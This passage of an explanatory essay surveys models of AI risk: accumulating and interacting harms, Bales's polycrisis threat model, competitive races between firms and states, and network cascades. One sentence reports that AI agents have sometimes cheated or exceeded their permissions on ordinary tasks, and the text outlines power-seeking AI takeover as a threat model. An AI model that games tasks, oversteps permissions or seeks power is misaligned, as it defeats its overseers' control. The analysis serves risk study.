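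Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that such a process is too complicated to predict by calling for better monitoring. Bodies in different sectors would track disruptions and share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She also calls for central oversight of the most advanced AI. She leaves open where the danger thresholds lie.

Some of the slower harms may be hard to detect. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) uses "accumulative" more narrowly, for harm that develops through repeated everyday use of AI. Its example is a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that others can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, so an inspector who reads any single one finds nothing wrong. But over many sessions, the person may find other explanations harder to consider.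 If the person becomes isolated, it is hard to tell whether the assistant contributed or the isolation led them to the assistant.

Studies of social media provide evidence for parts of this process. Li and colleagues cite research in which users who got approval for expressing moral outrage expressed more of it later. They also cite a study of adolescents that linked social media use to better momentary well-being in some and worse in others, a difference that an average would hide. Neither finding concerns collapse. Li and colleagues add that repeated use can help people and that a later exchange can correct an earlier mistake, so small harms do not always grow into larger ones.

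### Harms that make each other worse

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Bales (2025) breaks a similar worry into three claims, which he labels HARMS, INTERACTION and CATASTROPHE. A polycrisis is a set of harms that interact and together do more damage than they would separately. Bales doesn't argue that one is likely, and compares his task to NASA's when it studies how a space mission could fail.

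He makes three assumptions about the coming decades:

- Power stays spread among many people and institutions, and no single actor can defy the rest of the world.
- Change speeds up, but people can still engage with it, at least with the help of AI tools and more agile institutions.
- AI agents become common, but none has unlimited ambitions like the paperclip maker's or pursues harmless-looking goals by radically unexpected means.

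Bales finalised the paper in February 2025. By October 2026 his assumption about pace looked weaker but still held. AI had improved so quickly that his description of language models' hacking abilities as rudimentary was out of date. But he meant to exclude radical change within weeks or even hours, too fast for people to respond usefully, and that hadn't happened. Legislators, unions and protesters were still contesting how companies use AI.

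The assumption about agents has held up less consistently. As Bales expected, no agent with unlimited ambitions has appeared. But the assumption that agents won't use unexpected means looks weaker, since they have sometimes cheated or exceeded their permissions to complete ordinary tasks. If the assumptions about pace and agents failed outright, a sudden takeover would become more likely, and the slower mechanisms Bales describes would matter less.

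HARMS is the claim that AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm. Bales's candidates are cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, lower wages or unemployment, and concentrated wealth and power. The evidence for them is uneven. The WannaCry cyberattack, which did not use AI, cost the British health service £92 million. But Bales concedes that disinformation campaigns had plausibly had little effect on election results so far, and that new kinds of work might make up for lost jobs. These doubts don't refute HARMS, because only some of the candidates need to occur.

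INTERACTION is the claim that the harms together will do much more damage than they would separately. For example, a hypothetical region has 1,000 intensive-care beds, and patients normally occupy 600 of them. A cyberattack on hospitals puts 300 beds out of use, and an outbreak of an engineered disease brings in 350 extra patients. The region would have enough beds if only one of these happened, but if both happened at once, it would be 250 beds short.

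| Situation | Patients | Working beds | Patients without a bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 600 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Cyberattack alone | 600 | 700 | 0 |
| Outbreak alone | 950 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Both at once | 950 | 700 | 250 |

Neither the outbreak nor the computer failure alone would leave any patient without a bed, but together they leave 250 people without intensive care, because both use up the same spare capacity and there is only enough for one of them. Everyone would get a bed if the hospitals had 300 more, or if the outbreak came after they had repaired their computers.

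Bales makes the same argument about a society's general ability to deal with problems, and describes four ways AI could weaken it. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest, as people shut out of the elite recruit alienated citizens against it. Repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, just as Covid at its peak left British hospitals with little capacity to spare. Rich people protected by private hospitals and gated communities would have less reason to fix what harms everyone else. Disinformation could keep people from agreeing on what the problem is.

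Interactions can also reduce harm. A dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, and AI could make governments more capable. Bales mentions both possibilities but sets them aside because he wants to understand the cases that go badly wrong. That is a reasonable way to describe a danger, but we learn little from it about how likely the danger is.

CATASTROPHE is the claim that the combined damage could cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. Bales considers three main outcomes:

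- **Extreme concentration of power.** A few rulers, companies or countries gain power through unequal access to AI, and use surveillance and automated armies to keep it.
- **Systemic disempowerment.** Competing groups delegate so much to AI that no human is in charge, much as in gradual disempowerment.
- **AI takeover.** Power-seeking AI systems seize control. A society in polycrisis would be slower to recognise the threat and agree on a response, and powerful actors might already have given their AI systems great authority.

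Bales supports the link between concentrated power and takeover by citing a historical explanation of why the Spanish conquered much of South America more easily than North America. Where power was already concentrated, a single strike could capture much of it.

The route to concentrated power contains a tension, because the interacting harms weaken governments, while the outcome requires governments or companies with unprecedented control. Bales suggests that some states could weaken while others grow stronger, or that a weakened state could fall to a coup whose leaders then build a powerful dictatorship. Both are possible, but each requires something beyond the harms, such as a group able to seize a failing state and govern it effectively.

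### Feedback that resists harm

Harm can also provoke people into stopping it. In August 2026 Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, published *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of Kasirzadeh's scenario and of *Gradual Disempowerment*. He objects that both include only positive feedback, in which harm leads to more harm. Protest, regulation and refusal to use AI can all act as negative feedback, which works against a change.

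Jedlička's historical examples include English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He sees early counterparts in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to poison training data, and screenwriters' demands for rules on AI. Many workers now under threat are highly skilled, which may help them organise. He also thinks a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely, because the European Union's social protections may cushion job losses and China's government can restrict deployment directly.

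The expectation of advanced AI could itself cause sudden social change. When customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Jedlička applies the same logic to the technological singularity, a predicted threshold beyond which AI progress accelerates beyond human control. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden social change that people cause because they expect that threshold. Governments or mass movements might act so forcefully that they redirect or stop AI, which would make the prediction self-defeating. Ordinary protests and delayed laws count as a social singularity only if they become strong enough to change how AI develops or how people use it.

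Kasirzadeh includes some negative feedback, so the charge that she leaves it out altogether is too strong. Her diagram of accumulating harm zigzags, with local recoveries along a worsening trend, and she refers to a threshold beyond which negative feedback can no longer contain the process. She also mentions citizens who resist surveillance, though in her account governments respond by watching them more closely. Jedlička is right in a narrower sense, because people in the scenario never resist to lasting effect and Kasirzadeh doesn't explain why.

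Whether resistance is enough depends on how fast people repair the damage. Suppose a society suffers 10 units of new damage a year and repairs 20% of whatever has built up. Damage rises until yearly repairs equal yearly harm, at 50 units. A society that collapses at 100 units would therefore survive, however long the harms continued. Now suppose the harms weaken the institutions that make repairs, so that the society repairs only 5% of the damage a year. Damage would then rise from 50 units toward a new level of 200, passing 100 in the eighth year.

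The figures are invented, but they show that the disagreement is about the rate of repair, which nobody in this debate has measured. Jedlička gives reasons to expect stronger repair as people notice the harm and organise against it, while Bales's four mechanisms are reasons to expect weaker repair.

The critique therefore undermines a smooth, unopposed slide into collapse, but it doesn't rule out collapse. The machine-breakers resisted fiercely, but the direct impact was often short-lived. Resistance can also add to the damage, since Jedlička expects conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people it displaces. He warns against survivorship bias, here the assumption that humanity will cope with AI because it coped with earlier technologies. He also accepts that people could lose control of AI permanently, and that a gradual scenario could run for a long time before unrest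 interrupts it. His critique doesn't address Bales, who acknowledged offsetting effects and deliberately left them out.

### From severe damage to permanent damage

A worldwide collapse would be an existential catastrophe only if humanity could never recover most of what it lost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats failure to recover as a separate step that needs its own argument, however severe the damage. To recover, survivors would need enough capacity to build a viable human future, but they wouldn't have to restore today's institutions or technology.

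Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites Covid, which began in one region and quickly disrupted economies everywhere. The example supports the claim that harm can spread fast and far, but not that the harm would last. It also partly counts against her reply, because most economies resumed growing within a couple of years and international networks helped to distribute vaccines.

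Her reply would be stronger if it were about outside help. When the western Roman Empire broke up, many of its cities shrank for centuries, but the eastern empire survived, and scholars there and in the Islamic world preserved much ancient learning. A global collapse might leave no region able to help in this way. But the trigger in Kasirzadeh's scenario hits three continents, so the collapse would be global only if the crashes and wars that followed ruined the others. Some region is more likely to keep functioning if countries adopt and govern AI as differently as Jedlička expects.

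Even if no region did, survivors would inherit books, tools and refined metal. They might lack easily mined coal and oil, which could make industry much harder to rebuild. Someone who argues that collapse would be permanent has to show that people couldn't overcome such obstacles even over many centuries. Kasirzadeh calls recovery in her scenario "extremely challenging" and permanent collapse a real possibility, but she doesn't identify what would keep people from rebuilding.

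The outcomes Bales describes are more plausibly permanent, because someone could be working to preserve them. Survivors of a collapse are free to rebuild, whereas a dictatorship can stop people from trying to change it. Past dictatorships have fallen to foreign armies, struggles over succession, and soldiers who refused to shoot. Automated armies could remove the risk that soldiers refuse, but rival states would remain unless one power controlled the world. Bales claims only that concentrated power might persist for a long time, and that if it did, it might destroy humanity's potential. He gives less reason to think it would outlast every rival and every ruler's death.

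An AI takeover could be harder to reverse, since AI systems don't age and can copy themselves. But its permanence would come from the systems' abilities and goals, and the polycrisis would only have made the takeover more likely to succeed.

The argument that smaller harms could add up to collapse is stronger when those harms are treated as a risk factor. Bales notes that a society with less capacity to respond would be more vulnerable to a pandemic or nuclear war. This only requires people to still be dealing with earlier damage when the next emergency arrives. Researchers can look for evidence in how hospitals, power companies and governments cope with a second emergency before they have recovered from the first.

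## Models of competition between companies and between states

Competition plays a large role in the arguments about both lost influence and accumulating harm, because it keeps companies and governments handing work to AI after they have reason to stop. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of such rivalries. These models show which assumptions a conclusion needs, and a small change in those assumptions sometimes reverses the conclusion, but the models can't show that real companies behave as assumed.

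### How competition erodes values

Competition can remove a value by changing people's choices or by driving out the people who act on it. Suppose a factory owner likes to give long holidays, and a rival who gives short ones undercuts her prices. She may shorten the holidays to stay in business, or keep them and go bankrupt while the rival takes her customers. The long holidays disappear either way, even though in the second case she never changed her mind.

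The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution* considers an extreme case of selection, in which minds copy themselves and compete for resources. Minds that spend time on play or art would multiply more slowly than minds that only work, and if consciousness turned out to be a disadvantage, selection could remove that too. Bostrom thought preventing this would take a "singleton", a single decision-making authority at the top of the world order.

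Dafoe's 2020 essay on AI governance called this process "value erosion" and applied it to companies and countries. His later handbook chapter, *AI Governance*, adds an example from Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing. Zuckerberg planned to answer any proposal to break up Facebook by saying that it would strengthen Chinese companies, which made foreign rivalry a reason to give up the value of a market without monopolies.

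One objection is that people have grown richer and freer during two centuries of fierce competition. Dafoe replies that competition may have favoured people only because industry needed their labour, a need that Kulveit and colleagues think AI could end. He adds that life did not obviously improve after earlier revolutions, such as the adoption of farming. These are good reasons not to assume the trend will continue, but they aren't evidence that it has reversed.

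In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes value erosion from ordinary waste, such as an arms race. The parties to an arms race would all prefer smaller arsenals, so they share a reason to make an agreement, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will help them make one. He worries more about cases where good values are themselves a handicap.

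The usual reply to that worry is the "strategy-stealing assumption", Paul Christiano's term for the idea that patient actors with good values can copy whatever strategy wins. Carlsmith's example is a utilitarian who competes with a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. Both gather resources in the same way until the end, when the machine makes paperclips and the utilitarian creates happiness.

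Carlsmith's main counterexample is agents with "locust-like" values, who want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Suppose burning up a galaxy gets a fleet to the next one 1% sooner. A utilitarian and a paperclip maker would both want to use the galaxy, so they could agree not to burn it. Locusts would refuse because they value the burning itself. Good actors may also lose because they won't lie, must protect frail human bodies, or stop to reflect.

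Agreement can't solve this, so someone would have to keep locust-like agents from arising or growing powerful. Carlsmith is frightened by the control this might require, but thinks the best futures would probably need a good deal of it. One commenter was less worried, putting the chance that defence beats attack in space at perhaps 80%. On that estimate, ignoring locusts altogether would lose about a fifth of the future's expected value.

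Strategy stealing also requires that a competitor can postpone acting on its values until it has won. A company can do this with charitable giving, but a developer can't do it with caution, because the danger comes during the race.

### A contest with numbers

Economists use a model called a Tullock contest to study how much rivals sacrifice to win. Each of *n* rivals spends some amount trying to win a prize worth *V*, and each rival's chance of winning equals its share of all spending. No rival recovers what it spends, whether it wins or loses. The spending can stand for anything a competitor gives up to win, including privacy, leisure or profit.

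If one rival spends *x* and the others together spend *y*, the first expects to gain *Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*. One more unit of spending brings in *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)², and the rival keeps spending until this falls to 1, the cost of the unit. When all *n* rivals are alike, *y* is (*n* − 1)*x*, and each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*². The table gives the results for a prize *V* of 100.

| Rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Each expects to gain |
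|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Each rival spends less as more rivals join, because the chance of winning shrinks and losers pay too. Total spending still rises, from half the prize with two rivals to four fifths with five. The spending doesn't change the odds, since two rivals who each spent 1 would also win half the time.

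The rivals can't easily save the money by agreeing to spend less. If two companies agree to spend 5 each, each expects to gain 45. But a company that secretly raises its spending to 15 wins three times out of four and expects to gain 60, while its partner's expected gain drops to 20.

The exact fraction of the prize's value that rivals spend depends on how spending affects the result. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) notes that rivals together spend as much as the prize is worth when the chance of winning responds sharply enough to spending, for example when it depends on the square of each rival's spending. Hartley (2001) shows that total spending approaches the value of the prize in contests with many contestants, even if they differ, provided that extra spending has diminishing returns and the first unit's effect is limited. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026)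 proves that, under its assumptions, total spending in contests fought over several rounds is always less than the value of the prize, although the upper limit approaches that value as the minimum number of rounds increases.

The model also counts all spending as waste. Much of what AI companies spend to win produces things that customers want, so the table overstates the loss from commercial competition. The model fits lobbying or an arms race better.

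### Races in which speed costs safety

In a race model of AI safety, rivals give up precaution instead of money, which changes the effect of adding more rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

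Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only if the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The expected gain and expected loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. When μ and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the safety level falls to 1/5 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

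These are the same fractions as in the spending contest, but here they are the chance of disaster, and each team becomes more reckless as the field grows. In the spending contest, a competitor pays whether it wins or loses, so it holds back when its chance of winning is small. In the race, a team's own recklessness harms it only if it wins. With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, but the advantage from cutting safety is as large as before.

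Lower enmity makes the race safer. If *e* falls to 0.5, two teams choose full safety, and the risk with five teams drops to 60%. The risk rises when teams can see each other's capabilities, from 50% to 67% for two teams at full enmity, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

Even in this model, adding teams doesn't always raise the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. With *e* at 0.5 and μ at 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. With μ at 6, so that skill matters much more than cutting corners, the same change lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%.

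*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide scarce resources between building artificial general intelligence (AGI) quickly and building it safely. AGI means systems that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

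In the model, firms race to build AGI once there are more than a critical number of them, even though each expects AGI to be bad for it. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the model's creators work, quotes Dziuda as explaining that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it joins the race, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources makes AGI safer below the critical number but riskier above it. Policies that limit computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market with few firms.

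Polborn, who helped to build this model, had reached a different result a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that paper, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone's survival if it passes some unknown threshold. The danger comes mainly from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes the group less reckless. A plausible explanation is that pushing towards the threshold endangers a player even if someone else wins, which makes recklessness more like spending in an ordinary contest.

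Competition can also make companies too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when firms deploy a risky system. If being first is very profitable, they deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But a firm can also learn from a rival's trial without bearing its risk, so each may wait too long for another to go first. A regulator who knew only the number of competitors couldn't tell which problem to expect.

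### Whether competition or harm to others is at fault

A reader of Dafoe's 2020 essay objected that competition often rewards safety, as it does among carmakers. But companies leave out precautions that buyers don't want. When Ford sold seat belts as a $27 option, only 2% of its buyers took them, according to a figure cited in the discussion. The reader agreed that competition would make AI less safe, but attributed this to harm to third parties, which economists call an externality. The reader argued that AI safety wouldn't be a big problem if AGI threatened only its developers and their customers.

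Dafoe answered that he meant safety for the developer and perhaps the world, specifically the part that doesn't help a company win. If customers reward a precaution, companies will compete to provide it. He accepted that harm to outsiders makes a race much worse, but argued that rivals can also sacrifice too much when the harm falls only on themselves. His example was an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays and only the highest gets the prize. Bidders choose freely and each bears only their own costs, yet together they waste resources. A race also has its own externality, because whatever raises one rival's chance of winning lowers everyone else's.

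He described competitive pressure as how much extra effort improves a competitor's chance of winning. A lottery creates no pressure, and neither does a race whose leader is far ahead. The pressure is greatest when rivals are nearly even.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. Liability law could help if the main problem is harm to outsiders, because it would make developers pay for the damage. But if the main problem is the incentive to win the prize, a developer could still take too many risks even if it had to pay for all the damage they caused.

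Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the two effects. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the share of computing power that each could spend on research, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

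Gan then finds that removing the prize for being first would close over 90% of that gap, but only if the prize is removed before the externality. Averaged over both orders of removal, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% when it is 25%. On this accounting, the reader and Dafoe are each right about a large part of the problem.

The percentages are illustrative, and one step in the model favours Dafoe's view. Gan assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into research, then sets the pull of the prize at whatever strength would explain that choice. The effect of anything else that makes companies hurry, such as overconfidence, would therefore be counted as part of that pull. The model also leaves customers out of the companies' payoffs, so it can't be used to test how far customers would reward safety.

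Publishing research would remove both effects in an ideal case. If every company released its findings at once, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added. But Gan notes that in practice companies publish late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### Whether rivals would hold back if others did

Many discussions treat the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Whether this is right depends on how dangerous the technology is. In a hypothetical example, two developers each value their current life at 50. If one builds AGI safely before the other, it gets 100 and the other gets 20. If both build it, each has an even chance of being first. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing and is equally likely whether one or both build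 AGI.

| Chance of catastrophe | Neither builds | Only you build | Only your rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 80 | 16 | 48 |
| 60% | 50 | 40 | 8 | 24 |

At 20% this is a prisoner's dilemma, because you do better by building whether your rival holds off (80 against 50) or builds (48 against 16). At 60% you still do better by building if your rival builds, but if your rival holds off, you do better by holding off too. So if each side is confident that the other will hold off, neither has a reason to build.

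*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", in which firms invest and deploy as fast as possible despite an expected loss. It argues that the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision, because the disaster would strike both firms anyway and only the winner has a chance of controlling AGI. The two right-hand columns of the table show this pattern, since building is better than holding off at either level of risk. But the argument depends on the rival being certain to build. The paper proposes liability as a deterrent, on the grounds that a developer who fears smaller accidents will also take fewer of the largest risks.

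*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the AI race. It argues that supporters of racing overestimate the benefits, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a country can create the rival it fears by racing. Others doubt that restraint could last. In 2024 the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". Trust is harder to build if the first winner gains a permanent advantage, because cheating can't be punished in a later round.

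*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose from moment to moment how fast to develop their technology, while safety research advances at a steady pace. Whenever the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Firms with equally advanced technology pause if they are only a little ahead of safety research, but race if they are far ahead, because safety research would then take longer to catch up. Firms can still race even when safety research advances almost as fast as they can.

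The models differ on how much one company can slow the race by itself. UChicago Harris reports that if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and slower progress, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, competitors slow down only partially, and under some prize structures they may not slow down at all, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every company. Voluntary promises about audits and safety controls don't slow the race in Gan's model if each company can still choose its own speed.

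There is less evidence on how players actually behave. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that a player's position in the race and the opponent's behaviour influenced unsafe choices. This supports the idea that players who fall behind take more risks, but the game was short and the findings came from analyses that were not preregistered. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment didn't test what players do when their risks endanger others.

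### Rivalry between states

Unlike companies, states have no higher authority they can ask to impose a common rule. When a state arms itself for protection, its neighbours feel less safe and arm too, which political scientists call the security dilemma. AI could worsen it in four ways.

AI might change the balance between attack and defence. If automated weapons or cyber tools made attack easier than defence, even a state with no wish to conquer anyone would have more reason to strike first. AI could also favour defence, since a state can use the same tools to find weaknesses in its own networks and guard them. There is no general rule for which side AI will favour, and the answer may differ between the sea, the air and computer networks.

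AI could also make nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and a rival has a 30% chance of finding and sinking each one. On average seven survive, and the chance of losing all ten is about one in 170,000. If AI analysis of sonar and satellite data raises the rival's chance to 90% per submarine, one survives on average, and the chance of losing all ten is 35%. These figures assume that the searches are independent. If one detection system guides them all, they may succeed or fail together, which makes losing all ten more likely.

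Attacking would still be extremely risky at 90%, because one surviving submarine can destroy many cities. The defender's behavior may change more. A government that doubts its submarines would survive may prepare to launch as soon as it receives a warning, or let junior commanders fire without orders. Either precaution makes accidental war more likely. This can happen even if the rival lacks the new capability, as long as the defender believes the rival might have it. Better decoys and quieter submarines could restore confidence, but the defender would have to trust them before a crisis.

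AI could also shorten decision time. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and leaders already have only part of that time to decide whether a warning is real. Dafoe points to the danger of a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate faster than people can manage. The pressure to automate is strongest in cyber conflict, where waiting for human approval could mean losing. He also cites a 2018 assessment that even supporters of human control in the American defence department accept that it is impossible when a response must be instant. Some analysts therefore want to insulate nuclear command systems from AI-driven cyber operations. AI could also lengthen decision time, for instance by recognising false alarms sooner, but leaders would benefit only if they trusted it.

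Finally, rapid shifts in power make promises hard to keep. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Today they are equally strong, so each would expect 40 from fighting. Next year AI will give one of them an 80% chance of victory. That state could then expect 70 from a war and would accept no less in a negotiation, leaving at most 30 for the weaker one. The weaker state therefore does better by fighting now, for an expected 40.

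Both states would prefer a permanent division that gave 45 to the declining state and 55 to the rising one. But the rising state will have reason to demand more next year, and nobody can force it to keep the agreement. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It can arise from a large, foreseeable change in power, even without hostility or misunderstanding.

Much therefore depends on how long a lead in AI would last. RAND has modelled two competing economies to find out when economic feedback turns a temporary lead into a lasting one. It warns that states could overreact to a lead that would have faded, or overlook one that would have lasted. In the example above, the declining state would have no reason to fight if it expected to catch up before its rival could use the advantage.

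Treaties can help if each side can check the other. Dafoe describes the main obstacle as a trade-off between transparency and security, because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also learn where and how to attack. He expects military AI to be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Its components have far more civilian uses, and outsiders can observe a nuclear test more easily than a new cyber weapon. A nuclear state also gains little from more warheads once it can reliably retaliate, while a lead in AI may keep bringing advantages.

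To estimate how much danger states might accept, Dafoe uses a war-of-attrition model, in which two players raise the risk until one gives up. Under standard assumptions, each player loses an average of a third of what the prize is worth to it. If leaders thought that winning the AI race would improve their position as much as a nuclear war would damage it, they might accept up to a 33% chance of such a war. This figure is illustrative. It is also an average, so a leader who wanted the prize more than most would accept a higher risk.

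Real leaders could get worse results than the model's rational players, because they may overestimate their own caution or treat backing down as a humiliation. In an all-pay auction, where losers also pay their bids, the bids can add up to far more than the prize is worth, because bidders who are losing keep going in the hope of saving what they have spent. But states have been more restrained than many experts expected. Early advocates of nuclear control predicted apocalypse unless the world united. It didn't unite, yet no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Scholars credit this partly to a taboo that these models leave out.

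## Models of how failures spread

Competitors in a race have reasons to cut their reserves and to buy whatever tools their rivals find useful. Both habits matter when something breaks, because how far the damage spreads depends largely on connection, tight coupling and shared weakness.

Systems are connected when one needs something from another, as a hospital needs electricity. Connections can spread failures, but they also protect people, because a region that runs short of food or power can draw on its neighbours. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, illustrate this trade-off with 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once.

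Systems are tightly coupled when a failure in one reaches the next before anyone can react or use a reserve. The sociologist Charles Perrow popularized the term in his work on industrial accidents. For example, a shop that restocks every morning and keeps no spare stock has empty shelves by evening if it misses a delivery. Automated markets can leave too little time to react, as in the 2010 Flash Crash, which briefly erased nearly a trillion dollars. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulate a market in which hundreds of AI agents sell on a fake headline. In the simulation, the trading pause that American exchanges use never starts, but an automatic halt that doesn't wait for the AI model prevents the crash.

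Controls that are adequate on an ordinary day may also fail in a crisis. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. On an ordinary day, an AI agent could do 0.3 units of harm, and the controls could stop 1.5. In a crisis, the potential harm rises to 2.2 units, while overloaded reviewers can stop only 0.6.

When many systems share a weakness, such as a bug in software they all use, whatever brings down one can more easily bring down its neighbours. A shared weakness can also make unconnected systems fail at the same time, which isn't itself a cascade but can start one in many places.

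### The branching model

The simplest model of a cascade has one number, R, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. One failure leads to R more, those lead to R², and so on. The expected total is 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1 − R) if R is below 1.

| R | Expected total, including the first failure |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No finite limit |

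Small changes matter most when R is close to 1. If a failing firm has ten partners and each has a 9% chance of failing as a result, R is 0.9 and the expected total is 10 failures. If every firm takes on one more partner, R rises to 0.99 and the expected total rises to 100.

Outcomes vary widely around these averages. With ten partners and a 9% chance each, about 39% of first failures cause no others, and rare long chains account for much of the average. A history of small incidents is therefore weak evidence that R is safely low.

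Real systems are finite, so a cascade with R above 1 ends when nothing is left to fail or when people cut the connections. R can also change during a cascade, rising if repair crews are exhausted and falling if firms anticipate the failures and prepare.

### Thresholds in networks

The same threshold appears in large networks with random links, where R is the average number of links per system multiplied by the chance that a failure passes along a link. When R is above 1, a large cascade reaches a share S of the network that satisfies S = 1 − e^(−RS). This is because, if a share S has failed, an average of RS failures reach any given system, and the chance that none reaches it is e^(−RS).

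When R is 1 or less, the only solution is zero, so a cascade affects a negligible share of the network. At R = 1.2, a large cascade reaches 31% of the network, and at R = 2 it reaches 80%. Even above the threshold, the first failure can die out by chance. At R = 1.2, a randomly placed first failure starts a large cascade only 31% of the time.

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks that depend on each other. For example, power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. The model pairs stations and computers one to one. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it is still linked to the main body of its own network.

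When some power stations fail, their computers fail too. This splits the computer network, and computers cut off from its main part stop working. Their stations then shut down, which splits the power network further. Failures keep spreading between the two networks until no more stations or computers fail, or none are left.

A single random network falls apart when its average number of links per node drops below 1, but the paired networks fall apart below about 2.45. For example, if a single network starts with an average of four links per node and loses a random 38% of its nodes, about 55% of the original nodes still work. Further losses shrink that share gradually, and it reaches zero only when 75% of the nodes are gone. If one of two paired networks suffers the same 38% loss, only about 37% of each network still works, and a 39% loss destroys almost everything. *Cascading Failures in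 Complex Networks* (2020) describes the same contrast between gradual decline in isolated networks and abrupt collapse in interdependent ones.

A few highly connected hubs help a single network survive random failures. In the paired networks, however, a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner that is easily cut off, so paired networks with a few big hubs collapse sooner than those with evenly spread links.

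Just past the threshold, the collapse takes many rounds of small losses. Engineers would have time to intervene if each round took a day, but not if it took a second, so tight coupling makes the threshold more dangerous.

These results come from idealised networks with random wiring, no repairs and complete dependence. Real hospitals have generators, and some power stations can run under manual control. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) extends the analysis to networks that depend on each other only partly. If enough nodes can work without a partner, the collapse becomes gradual again. Backups can therefore change how the whole system fails, as well as protecting the institutions that own them.

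### Correlated errors and monoculture

Correlated errors are mistakes that different systems make on the same cases at the same time. If ten institutions each err in 5% of cases, independently, all ten err together in about one in ten trillion cases. If they all use one model with the same error rate, they all err together in 5% of cases. The average number of errors is the same, but independent errors are scattered, so another institution can often catch or make up for them.

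Even if only a tenth of each institution's errors came from a common source, all ten institutions would err together in about 0.5% of cases, tens of billions of times as often as if their errors were independent.

A shared model may still be worth having if it is more accurate, but it can make system-wide failure more likely even while reducing each institution's errors. In a hypothetical system that can cope with three of its ten institutions failing but not four, institutions that err independently 5% of the time would overwhelm it about 0.1% of the time. If all ten adopted one model that errs 1% of the time, each would make a fifth as many mistakes, but the system would be overwhelmed ten times as often because they would all err at once.

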